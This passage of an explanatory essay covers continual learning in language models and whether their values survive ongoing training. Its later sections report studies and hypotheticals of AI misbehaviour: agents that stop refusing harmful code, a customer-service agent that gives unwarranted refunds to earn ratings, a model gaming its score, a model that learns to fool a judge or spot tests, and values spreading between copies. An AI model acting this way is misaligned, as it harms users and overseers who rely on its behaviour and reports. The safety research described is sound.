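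The last experiment most closely resembles the freight company example. An agent worked in a copy of Gmail on chains of tasks in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Giving a 32-billion-weight model a playbook raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on successful sessions from a stronger agent raised its success rate from zero to 40%, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. The models and training material differed too much to tell which approach was better.

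The study concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. That may be too strong, because none of the eight methods could search a store of documents. Looking up a changed fact is the obvious way to handle it, and a company could keep separate instructions for tools, finance and biology instead of overwriting one prompt. Outside aids seem to be enough when someone can write the new information down and the software can find it. The case for changing weights is stronger when the lesson is spread thinly over thousands of examples, like the pattern in the annual reports. Most of the results also come from one small model that wasn't allowed to reason before answering, so a frontier model might use its notes better.

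### Fifty facts, one after another

Two papers from late 2026 deal with accumulating many lessons over time. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, built on context distillation and tested their method on models with 4 billion to 120 billion weights. The model thinks up situations in which a piece of text would be useful, writes questions about them, and answers them with the text in its context. The method then trains new weights to reproduce those answers without the text.

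Cortex adds new weights only to the feedforward networks. Dherin and colleagues proved that a suitable change to the weights there can make up for missing context. One version adds low-rank tables to the existing weights, and the other adds new units. After each lesson, Cortex freezes the new weights so that later lessons can't overwrite them. It also keeps the old questions and mixes them into later training, much as the brain seems to mix old memories with new ones during replay.

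Zhang and colleagues report how much of the benefit of the context survives:

recovery = (score after the update − original score) / (score with the text in context − original score)

If a manual raises a model's score from 20% to 80%, and an updated model scores 65% without the manual, the recovery rate is 45/60, or 75%. Retention is the share of the model's original score on unrelated tests that it keeps after the update.

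In one experiment, a 14-billion-weight model was taught 50 new facts in sequence. At the end, the version with added units had a recovery rate of 88.9%, compared with 28.5% for the best older method, and a retention rate of 99.8%. Its recovery rate for the first ten facts was still 97.2% after 40 more lessons. This is strong evidence that training on one thing after another doesn't have to cause forgetting.

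But fifty facts is very little. At no more than 141 tokens each, they would fill less than 1% of a million-token context window. Results were less consistent when the researchers taught models harder material, which was how to use 15 Python packages released too recently to be in their training data. This resembles learning a company's private code. A 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI recovered 91% to 93% of the benefit when it learned one package at a time, but only 45% to 59% when it learned all 15 together. OpenAI's 120-billion-weight model dropped much less, from 82% to 85% down to 73% to 80%, which fits Lampinen's point about scale.

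Catastrophic forgetting still occurred. In a simulated household, the 20-billion-weight model learned from experience equally well with both versions of Cortex, but its retention was 95% with added units and 23% with low-rank tables. In a customer service test, the same model's success rate was 60.3% without the lesson, 64.7% with notes in the context, and 56.3% with the low-rank version of Cortex.

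The right settings can also depend on the model. Han (2026), in *EVAF*, tested a system that updates a model's weights only when an experience is both surprising and emotionally charged, typically 3 to 8 times in 210 turns of text. Settings that worked on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, caused catastrophic forgetting in larger models, with up to 7 billion weights, until Han adjusted them. Han ran only a few trials of each model, but the result suggests that size alone doesn't prevent forgetting.

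### A year of conversations in one adapter

Doc-to-LoRA and Cortex both add weights as the material grows. Doc-to-LoRA stacks adapters for longer texts, but this works poorly for a long series of conversations. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, tested it on questions about people's past chats, and it answered between 1% and 4% of them correctly.

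Their own system keeps a memory of fixed size and revises it after every session. Leaving out a final rescaling step, the rule is

Qₜ = (1 − g) Qₜ₋₁ + g xₜ

where Q is the memory, x is what the system takes from the latest session, and g is a number between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the averaging rule behind complementary learning systems theory, with g as the learning rate. Here, though, a trained network sets g separately for each part of the memory, so a user's profession can stay fixed while a new address replaces the old one. A hypernetwork then turns Q into an adapter. The software also searches the old conversations and puts relevant passages in the context.

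Suri and Manocha tested three open models on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations.

| Model | Adapter alone | Search alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) | 21.9% | 40.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 22.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 23.8% | 47.7% | 55.3% |

The adapter alone did about half as well as a simple search. Combining the two worked better than search alone, adding 12 to 15 points when the search missed the relevant passage. In two of the three models, the adapter still added about 5 points when the researchers gave the model exactly the right passages. The researchers think it captures patterns that no single passage states, such as what someone generally prefers.

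On another benchmark, with histories about four and a half times as long, the adapter alone got about 15% right. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight did better than the adapter on the shorter histories, at 33% to 39%, but fell to 5% to 8% on the longer ones. The new method therefore loses less accuracy as histories grow, though its accuracy is still low. Building the adapter took about ten seconds per conversation on Qwen3, while Mem0, a popular system that extracts written notes, took over three minutes. With Qwen3 on the longer histories, Mem0 scored slightly higher than the full new system, but the difference could be due to chance.

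### What the leading developers do

Despite these methods, the largest AI companies still deploy models whose weights stay fixed during use. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once deployed, with a fixed knowledge cutoff. It proposes a sleep phase in which a model would work new facts into its weights while limiting catastrophic forgetting. In January the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 learn nothing from their conversations with users. OpenAI doesn't let customers fine-tune GPT-6 Astra. Cursor's model changes much more often, but all users of a given version get the same weights.

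Cost is one reason. A company can serve many users cheaply because its chips process their requests together with the same weights. If every user had a different model, much of that saving would disappear. Adapters reduce the problem because they can be small. Suri and Manocha's take up only about 7 megabytes each. A design like Hope, in which nearly all the weights can change, would make the problem much worse.

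Security is another reason. The commentator Sean Goedecke worries that attackers could plant something harmful in the weights and wait for the model to get access to payments.

### Do the pieces already exist?

Early in 2026, before most of these results, Samuel Knoche argued that the methods needed for continual learning in the weights already existed, citing mainly Titans and Nested Learning. Knoche expected them to reach frontier models before long, though perhaps in a different form, and thought the first customers would probably be companies that pay for a model trained on their own code, documents and messages. Knoche left open whether the methods would scale.

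Some methods for updating a deployed model's weights have achieved results that would have been reasonable to doubt a few years ago. Hypernetworks can now update a model with 284 billion weights, up from a previous maximum of 14 billion. Cortex preserved nearly all of a model's general ability through 50 lessons, and Cursor trains on its customers' sessions around the clock.

However, the successes come from different systems. The hypernetwork for the 284-billion-weight model handles one short document at a time. Cortex has accumulated 50 facts, and Suri and Manocha's system, which handles long histories, recalls less than a quarter of what people ask about unless it can also search the text. Cursor's training improves general habits and needs a huge number of sessions. The freight company would need all these abilities in one model, for thousands of lessons that overlap and sometimes contradict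 each other. It would also need a way to choose which lessons to learn, and Han's filter for surprise and emotion is only a crude start.

One reader of Knoche's argument thought the real shortage was training data. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better the next time, so models have few examples of the kind of learning they are supposed to do. Suri and Manocha faced a similar shortage because LoCoMo has only ten conversations, so they had to generate about 900,000 artificial histories to train their hypernetwork. Large AI companies have far more real sessions, which may give them an advantage that no published method reflects.

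The ability that Lampinen considers most important, using earlier learning to make later learning easier, is the least tested. Cortex's recovery score measures how much of each lesson survives, and its retention score measures how much else the lesson damages. Neither would show whether a model that had learned 14 Python packages could learn the fifteenth more easily.

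## Would a model that kept updating its weights learn as a person does?

Suppose these methods worked together, so that the freight company's agent started each morning with weights updated on the previous day's work. Whether it would then learn as the engineer does depends partly on what counts as continual learning, a term researchers define quite differently.

### Four standards

By the loosest standard, from Subramani, Arike and their co-authors, an agent is a continual learner if it receives persistent updates during deployment, whether in its weights, its notes, its tools or the software around it. *Continual Learning Exam* likewise accepts changes to the weights, stored state, or both. The agent already met this standard when it saved its first half page about rounding, so nightly training would only make it a better continual learner.

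*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes looking for evidence of learning in the agent's behavior. A notes folder can grow without the agent learning anything, and a longer context window or more computing time can raise a score. Under the paper's criteria, a gain should survive delay and interference, the agent should be able to revise it when the world changes, and it should help with tasks unlike the remembered ones. An agent whose rounding note helped only when the same bug came back would fail the last criterion.

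Byrnes defines real continual learning more strictly still, as understanding that keeps growing, with new concepts building on earlier ones. He doesn't count a searchable database or adapters generated from documents. A model that trained in a loop on its own output would at least be running a real learning algorithm, but he doubts that it would come up with useful new concepts. He doesn't object to others using the term more loosely. That seems fair, because a definition can't settle the more important disagreement about what notes can do.

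In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen worries that models separate short-term from long-term learning more sharply than brains do. The freight company's agent would keep that division even with nightly training, because each day's events would stay in the context window until the training ran. Lampinen thinks combining notes and retrieval with distillation into the weights may be enough, an approach held back mostly by practical problems such as the cost of updating a model differently for each user. Dorovatas and colleagues also favor a combination, with separate memory modules around a pretrained core. But Lampinen thinks models may instead need learning systems that work together at every timescale.

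The answer also depends on what counts as the learner. One of Byrnes's readers suggested treating ChatGPT as a single product with a long history. On that view, it has learned from complaints, corrections and failed answers, though slowly and with its developers doing much of the work.

### A comparison by feature

| Feature | A person | A model with frozen weights and notes | A model that keeps updating its weights |
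|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting effects of experience | Yes, though skills fade without use | Only what reaches the notes | Yes, if the update works |
| Revision of old concepts | Throughout life | In the notes only | Possible, but unreliable so far |
| Experience needed for a new skill | Often little | Little for simple tasks, unknown for whole fields | Often a lot; may improve |
| Timescales of learning | Milliseconds to decades | Context window and notes | Usually a fixed schedule, with more levels in a few designs |
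| Earlier learning helps later learning | Strongly | Within the limits of the context | Hardly tested |
| Copying | Impossible; others have to learn for themselves | Instant, including the notes | Instant, including everything learned |
| Undoing a lesson | Not at will | Someone deletes the note | Someone restores older weights |
| Pooling experience | Through talk, writing and imitation | Shared notes | Shared notes, joint training or merged weights |
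| Choice of what to learn from | The person, along with teachers and employers | Whoever manages the notes | Mostly the developer |

Persistence is the easiest gap to close. People forget, so a model wouldn't have to remember everything to match them, though some definitions of continual learning require better retention than people have.

Revising existing knowledge is harder. If the freight company starts storing prices in whole cents, the engineer stops worrying about double rounding and rethinks whatever depended on it, but still remembers everything about delivery dates. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses the term "catastrophic memorizing" for a model's failure to rewrite an outdated belief while keeping the rest of its knowledge. It contrasts sudden changes in facts with slow trends, where a learner should keep whatever holds from year to year and ignore the noise.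 An update rule that suits one kind of change can be wrong for the other. None of the eight methods in the study did best at everything, and the paper concludes that continual learning is not a single capability.

### How much experience would it need?

Changing the weights doesn't by itself make a learner efficient. As one commentator pointed out, a system could learn continually and still need as much data as current models and generalize as poorly. Cursor's updates use billions of tokens from users' sessions. The small transformers in Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiment trained on thousands of times as many examples as people did.

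The gap may be less permanent than those figures suggest. Models can often pick up a rule from a few examples in context, and context distillation can then move some of it into the weights. Distillation needs many practice questions, but the model can write them itself from a single document. The process requires little new experience but a lot of computation, somewhat like a rat replaying one run through a maze many times in its sleep. Nobody has shown that this works for a job as varied as the engineer's.

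Whether lessons would support one another is even less clear. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports a measure of how much earlier training prepares a model for tasks it hasn't trained on yet. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after training on the first i tasks, with i = 0 before any training. For K tasks, forward transfer is

FWT = [ Σ (R(k−1, k) − R(0, k)) ] / (K − 1), summed over k = 2, …, K

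Say a model trains on three software packages in turn. Training on the first raises its score on the second from 20% to 26%, and training on the first two raises its score on the third from 30% to 40%. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points. Backward transfer compares the final score on each old task with the score just after the model trained on it. Researchers usually use it to check for forgetting, but a positive value would mean that later training had improved scores on earlier tasks.

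But forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helps a model at the start of a new task, and doesn't measure how many examples the model then needs. The study also used a sequence of deliberately dissimilar subjects (tool use, finance and biology), so it is a better test of whether learning one interferes with another than of whether they help each other. *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to testing cumulative learning. Each of its tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass each level before moving to the next, so it can reuse and refine what it learned earlier.

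### What people can't do

Even if a model matched people on all of these features, its developer could still copy everything it had learned onto another machine in minutes. If a week of training went wrong, the developer could restore the previous week's weights, though that would also erase anything useful the model had learned since. The model's weights would change only in response to data and a training signal that someone (or some program) had selected, whereas people also learn things nobody planned to teach them.

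The most important difference may be that copies can pool their experience. If 1,000 copies of an agent each work 8 hours a day, they gather

1,000 × 8 = 8,000 hours a day

A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks puts in 2,000 hours a year, so the copies gather about four human working years every day. If they worked around the clock, they would gather twelve.

Much of that experience is repetition. Suppose a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting some rare problem on a given day. The chance that at least one of n copies meets it is

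1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 0.1% for one copy, about 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Pooling is very useful for problems like this. But if a problem turns up on half of all working days, about 500 of the 1,000 copies will meet it today, and most of them will learn the same thing.

Repetition has some value when outcomes vary by chance. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) note that an agent that acts on a single remembered experience behaves as if its learning rate were close to 1, so one odd event can mislead it. They recommend storing raw experiences from many agents and looking for patterns across them. They work for Kioxia, a memory chip maker with a commercial interest in storing everything, but their statistical point is sound, because averaging 100 independent outcomes makes the random error about ten times smaller.

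Four years' worth of hours in one day also differs from four years of learning, because a person's second year builds on the first, whereas 1,000 copies that start from the same weights each learn for only eight hours before their lessons are combined. Some subjects are easy to divide, such as London's 25,000 streets, of which each copy could learn 25. Extra copies would help much less with a subject like linear algebra, in which each idea depends on the last.

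### How much survives pooling

Sharing notes is the simplest way to pool experience, and experiments so far have found modest gains. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) describes a common store where many different agents save records of their attempts and look up one another's, which should reduce duplicated work. But according to *MemCo* (2026), when agents work in different environments, the value of a shared experience can depend on where the receiving agent is and what it has to decide.

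Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured the benefit of sharing experience between users. In their system, ShareMem, each user has a separate agent, and the agents share general procedures but keep each user's preferences private. On a test of finding the right steps on real websites, four models averaged 36.0% with no long-term memory, 43.3% with experience from their own user and 46.5% when they could also use other users' experience. The test left out the user's own experience with the website in question, so other users' experience may have helped more than it would in daily use. Sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience of its own.

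Knowledge of the particular user mattered much more in a test of errands such as deliveries and travel. The success rate of one model, Qwen 3.6, rose from 7% to 27% when it could look up its user's preferences, and only to 29% when it could also draw on other users' experience. In a coding test, the researchers also gave agents other users' preferences, labeled as hints from someone else. Three of the four models then did worse than with their own user's memory alone. Gemma 4, for example, dropped from 56.2 to 50.1 points out of 100.

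The freight company's procedure of checking whether two modules round the same price is worth sharing, but the statement "prices are in tenths of a cent" would mislead an agent at almost any other company.

Merging weights carries a similar risk. The simplest method starts with several models fine-tuned from the same original and averages their weights. If W₀ is the original and Δ₁ to Δₖ are the changes in k copies, the result is

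W = W₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

The merged model fully keeps any change that all the copies share. If only one copy in 1,000 learned about tenths of a cent, the merged model keeps a thousandth of the resulting change, which is probably too little to affect its answers. Other merging methods can reduce this dilution by scaling or trimming the changes before adding them.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well merged models predict text as the number of specialized models grows. With plain averaging and three other methods, the gains fell off roughly as 1/k. In simplified form, the prediction error is

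L(k) ≈ F + A/k

where F is a floor that gets lower as models get bigger, and A is the part of the error that merging can remove. Going from one model to ten removes 90% of A. The next 990 models remove only another 9.9%. This was a test of text prediction with specialists in different domains, so it can't show how much job skill 1,000 working agents would lose. But it gives little reason to expect that merging 1,000 copies would produce a model with 1,000 times the experience.

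A developer could instead collect the copies' records and train a single model on them. That avoids averaging, but common experiences would still outnumber rare ones, and the developer would have to decide how much to emphasize the rare ones.

### Patel's argument, and a change of mind

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) made the best-known case that pooled learning would be transformative. Patel argued that if models could learn on the job as people do, they could combine what all their copies learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence without further improvements in algorithms.

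Patel qualified the argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He relayed a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialized agents could go out to work and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind model", which would train on them in batches. But Patel expected progress to come in steps, with rival companies soon copying each one, and thought that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He also stressed that most skills are specific to their setting. A biologist had told him about examining slides to judge whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answered that each lab prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to train for each lab, and then for the next small task.

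*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also predicts diminishing returns from adding more agents. The first 1,000 agents working as consultants might each learn a lot, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. This fits the arithmetic of repeated experience and the results on merging, although neither is direct evidence about consultants.

A reader of the essay replied that a group of agents could learn a skill faster than a person even if it needed 1,000 times as much data, because tens of thousands of copies could collect the data at once. If a person needs 1,000 hours, the copies would need a million, which 20,000 of them could gather in 50 hours. The reader added that the group couldn't learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The calculation also assumes that every hour adds something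 new, which becomes less likely as the number of copies grows.

In November 2026 Patel moved the forecast forward, predicting superintelligence by 2030, for reasons that have little to do with pooled experience. In the earlier December essay, Patel had found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would work out how to build a machine that has them. In November Patel argued that they might, because AI research rewards whatever measurably improves a model and needs little new theory. Patel was impressed by AI's rapid progress in mathematics, and by Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

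Patel still thinks that learning on the job matters, but no longer expects progress to depend on it. In a follow-up, Patel named the speed of mastering an unfamiliar video game as a key difference between people and current AI. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on the small games of ARC-AGI-3, where it beat human performance on nearly every level, though larger games may be different.

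Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to surpass every human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives this about a 20% chance, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### Which inferences from people would then hold?

If weight updates worked well, it would be more reasonable to expect a model's abilities to grow long after release, as a person's do after school. Training would also be more comparable to a human lifetime, because it would continue while the model was in use. Tests at release would then be a less reliable guide to what the model could do a year later.

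Human history would also be better evidence that a model could master a field missing from its original training, but only if the model's lessons built on one another. A model could keep 10,000 separate facts in its weights and still be unable to use the first hundred to understand the next.

The time people take to learn over a career would still be a poor guide to how long such a model would take. Copies that pooled what they learned might pick up some common skills in days, but take longer than a person to learn something that happens once a year at one company.

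Human learning would also be a poor guide to who gets the new abilities. With pooled updates, a skill that thousands of customers need could reach all of them at once, but knowledge that only the freight company needs might never enter the shared weights. If the company had its own adapter, its agent would learn more like the engineer does, but it would no longer learn from the experience of 1,000 copies.

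## Would a model's values hold while it kept learning?

The freight company's engineer learns something new about billing nearly every week, but their reasons for doing the job well change much more slowly. They want the salary and their colleagues' respect, and they don't want to cheat customers. An agent that updated its weights every night would also need to keep its values through the updates, meaning the priorities that show in behavior such as refusing to help with a crime or admitting a mistake.

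### Drives that learning can't overwrite

People are born with drives such as hunger, an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes traces even people's most cherished values to innate drives, specifically the social instincts behind friendship, status-seeking and following norms. The genome builds these drives and experience doesn't rewrite it, so they keep rewarding and punishing behavior for life, whatever a person learns. Other people also reward and punish behavior. An engineer who cheats customers, for example, may lose friends as well as the job.

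A model has no separate drives of this kind. Its developers train it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and this training changes the same weights that hold its French grammar and its Python. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing keeps these values separate from the model's other learning. This matters little while the weights are frozen, because using the model changes neither. But nightly training on the billing system could also change what the agent refuses to do, and nothing would reverse that change unless its developers added a way to do so.

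However, people's wants can change even when their drives stay the same. Byrnes's fictional designer Ev gave people a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented ice cream. Some people now satisfy a drive to explore by staying indoors and playing video games. People even adjust the drives themselves, for example by taking Ozempic to reduce hunger. Byrnes thinks cultures with enough time and technology tend to find ever more direct ways of satisfying their drives.

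### How stable are adult values?

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) measured how the values of 1,599 Dutch people changed from 2008 to 2020. The participants, aged 16 to 84 at the start, answered questions in seven surveys about nine values, including security, power and concern for others. The researchers ranked each person's values in 2008 and in 2020 and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. The average was 0.61. It was 0.64 for baby boomers but 0.48 for millennials, the youngest group.

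The researchers also checked whether people who cared more than others about a value still did 12 years later. That correlation averaged 0.44, and even between surveys one to three years apart it was only 0.53. Few people can have changed that much in so short a time, so the questionnaire is probably imprecise. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives 0.83, a rough estimate of how much of the short-term stability lasted for 12 years.

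Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found that values kept changing up to age 40, though more slowly than in youth. They used one German survey that followed peace activists for 18 years and another that followed the general population for 26. As people got older, they gave more weight to helping others and to security and tradition, and less to power and success. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, these are the only two earlier studies to follow adults' values for so long, so the evidence comes from two rich, peaceful countries, Germany and the Netherlands.

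Unusual surroundings can also shift adult values, at least for a while. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* reports that, over a mission, astronauts came to value power and pleasure more and then less. Their concern for the people close to them fell and later recovered.

Adults' values therefore change, but they seldom reverse. But everyone in these studies still had their innate drives, and most presumably had family and friends, so the results can't show how stable a person's values would be without those drives and relationships.

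### What would tell a learning model that it was right?

Byrnes argues that a model's original values would not survive unlimited learning. He imagines models learning in a datacenter sealed off for centuries, where they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he expects that errors would build up until the process broke down. So they would need some ground truth, such as whether a proof passes a checker or a plan works. Training would favor whatever met that standard, which would make the standard act as an objective.

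This worries Byrnes because, as he explains in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he believes that today's language models get nearly all their abilities by imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. Training that selects actions only for their results doesn't have that restraint. It can turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying." Cursor's Composer showed a mild version of this when it asked questions instead of making risky edits, because questions couldn't lower its score.

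A toy calculation shows how the dilution might work. Let v be the strength of the model's original values, starting at 1, and suppose each update moves it a fraction ε of the way toward some target. If the work rewards results and nothing else, the target is 0 in the worst case, and after n updates

vₙ = (1 − ε)ⁿ

With an invented ε of 0.001, v falls to 0.37 after 1,000 updates and to 0.007 after 5,000. Real values are not a single number, and most work doesn't reward dishonesty, so the decline could be far slower or might not happen. But small changes in the same direction add up if nothing opposes them.

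Byrnes doesn't expect language models to manage such open-ended learning. He thinks the danger will more likely come from another kind of AI. One of his readers pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, which weakens the claim that imitation explains nearly everything. The argument is also about centuries of unsupervised discovery, whereas the freight company's agent would learn about invoices, with people checking its work.

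Human scientists also keep ideas that work, and doing so hasn't made them ruthless. Byrnes credits their social instincts. He hopes programmers can build something similar into AI, but says nobody yet knows how.

### Character training alongside the work

A researcher who debated this with Byrnes proposed continuing character training for as long as the model learns. In character training, developers write a description of how the model should behave and train it to give answers that fit. In the toy calculation, if a share c of the updates pulls v toward 1 and the rest pull it toward 0, then on average

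vₙ = c + (1 − c)(1 − ε)ⁿ

If one update in ten trains character, v levels off at 0.1 instead of falling to zero. The original values would keep some influence indefinitely, but we can't tell from the calculation how much is enough.

Byrnes replied that character training works because of what the model learned from human writing. In that writing, people who promise to be honest usually go on to say honest things. If every such promise on the internet came before a lie, training a model on the words "I will be honest" would teach it to lie. The further the weights move from that starting point, the less reason there is to expect the method to work. Developers could instead use a separate judge with frozen weights, but a model trained strongly to score well with the judge would learn to fool it, and weaker training might not prevent the drift.

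The other researcher also argued that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Someone who pursues a sales target and notices that it is hurting customers may drop the target. A model could similarly check each update against its current character. This seems promising for small updates, but a model whose values had already shifted a little would be checking against the shifted values.

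### Judging an outcome before knowing how to reach it

Beren Millidge is more optimistic, and argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that values should extend to new situations more easily than skills do. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. When developers train a model with human feedback, the part that scores its answers is often a small addition to a much larger network. A model that is uncertain whether an outcome is good can also assume it is bad, usually without harm.

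Byrnes illustrates the idea with a person who doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If people can give a model preferences at all, some of those preferences will cover things nobody can do yet. A model that learned biology after release would then already be against using it to make a plague.

This is a good argument that a model can understand what people value in new situations, but a weaker one that it will keep acting on that understanding while its weights change. Byrnes doubts that a motive to be helpful would survive repeated changes in the model's ideas and options. Millidge also acknowledges that a model trained hard against a scoring system may find weaknesses in it, and lists value drift among the ways AI could still go wrong.

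### How values could change on the job

Subramani, Arike and their co-authors describe three ways this might happen in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026).

One risk is that a model that keeps learning after release would train on work nobody selected with values in mind. A developer can remove tasks that reward bad behavior before release, but afterward the model would learn from whatever tasks customers bring. Work can change people in similar ways. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople may get better at manipulation. In one reported experiment, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. An agent that trained on a lot of such work might become more willing to deceive people in general.

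Values could also change through reflection. An agent that wants to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases where those aims conflict, and it may respond by putting one above the others. It might go further and treat all its values as examples of a single simpler one, which Richard Ngo calls value systematization. People do this too, as when someone moves from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism, the view that only total welfare matters. The result may be more concern for animals, or something most people would find appalling. An agent that keeps learning could save such a conclusion in its notes or weights.

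Copies of a model could also pass values to one another, as they would pass on skills if they pooled their experience. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post prompts that bring out the same persona in other chats. Copies that shared memories or weight updates could spread values without people's help. Alex Mallen argues that values which favor gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because they give a copy a reason to shape later copies. Changes in values are easier to spot in written notes than in weight updates, but notes are also easier to copy.

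The paper predicts that AI companies will avoid giving the general public agents whose weights can drift without limit, partly because notes may be good enough for most jobs. This prediction is less certain if unrestricted agents turn out to be much more capable, or if open models of this kind become common.

### Drift through the weights

Fine-tuning experiments have shown that safety training is easy to disturb. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave in areas unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

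Researchers have since found other unexpected triggers. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which training a model to be more helpful made it worse at keeping private information where it belonged. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Betley's co-author Owain Evans, writes that one model's unwanted traits may pass to another model trained on its output, even after developers remove the visibly bad examples. An agent that trained each night on its own sessions would also be training on model-written text.

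In these experiments, people chose the training data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that generate their own training data. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming problems and learns by trying to solve them. Every model they tested became less safe after this training. They also repeated the training on two models for 200 steps and ran a safety test every 10 steps. The scores declined gradually, although the training problems contained nothing openly harmful.

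An agent that had taught itself to use a computer changed in a similar way. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords, but after the training it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Shao and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting of risk awareness.

A short round of extra safety training helped only a little. In one 7-billion-weight model, it raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. This is some evidence against relying on occasional character training, but the extra training was brief and the model was small. The proposal to mix in character training would reward safe behavior during self-training, which none of these methods did.

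### Drift through stored memories

A system can also become less safe while its weights stay frozen. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, based on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model, work through three rounds of software repairs and write down the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those notes in its context.

| | Refused | Produced working harmful code |
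|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With notes | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With notes, and an instruction to treat them only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The notes were about fixing software. The weights were the same in every row, so deleting the notes would restore the original behavior. Drift in the weights is harder to undo without also losing useful lessons.

Notes can cause sudden changes as well as large ones. In another experiment, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated requests, and the researchers tested it every 10 rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its test results collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after refunding an unreasonable customer, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. At the freight company, one grateful customer could similarly teach the agent to write off invoices.

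Das and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3. Each agent worked as a personal assistant and could rewrite its own instructions, memory rules or tools, but not its weights. The researchers compared each one with a matching agent that didn't change itself. The self-changing agents usually completed more tasks but also made safety errors that the matching agents avoided, such as giving out private information. The researchers revised the tasks to find such errors, so the results don't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

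Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found that memories can cause harm just by piling up. They describe an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes about one diabetic patient and later puts them in a reply to another. They first counted errors over time as an agent handled an Enron employee's old emails. The count rose even for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as Enron headed for collapse. So they saved the agent's memory at several points and asked the same questions with each saved version. Errors due to memory became more common as the memory grew, both in office assistants and in agents that control a computer.

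Many of these failures happen without a change in the model's values. An assistant that mixes up two patients may value privacy as much as before but have the wrong record in its context. The refund agent's failure is closer to a change in values, because the agent had begun to pursue high ratings at its employer's expense. The harm to a customer may be the same in both cases, but better search could fix the medical assistant's mistake and wouldn't fix the refund agent's behavior.

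The speed of drift also varies a great deal. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a hypothetical loss of 1% of safe behavior in each generation would compound to about 40% after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent reused its experience of harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Its safety was poor to begin with and declined slowly, while the customer service agent collapsed within ten rounds.

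### Tests that go out of date

If a model changes after release, tests run before release apply to an earlier version of it. The Oxford group imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have good reasons for asking, such as testing their own company's security. CodeBot learns that giving in usually pleases people. After six months it refuses much less often, though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them.

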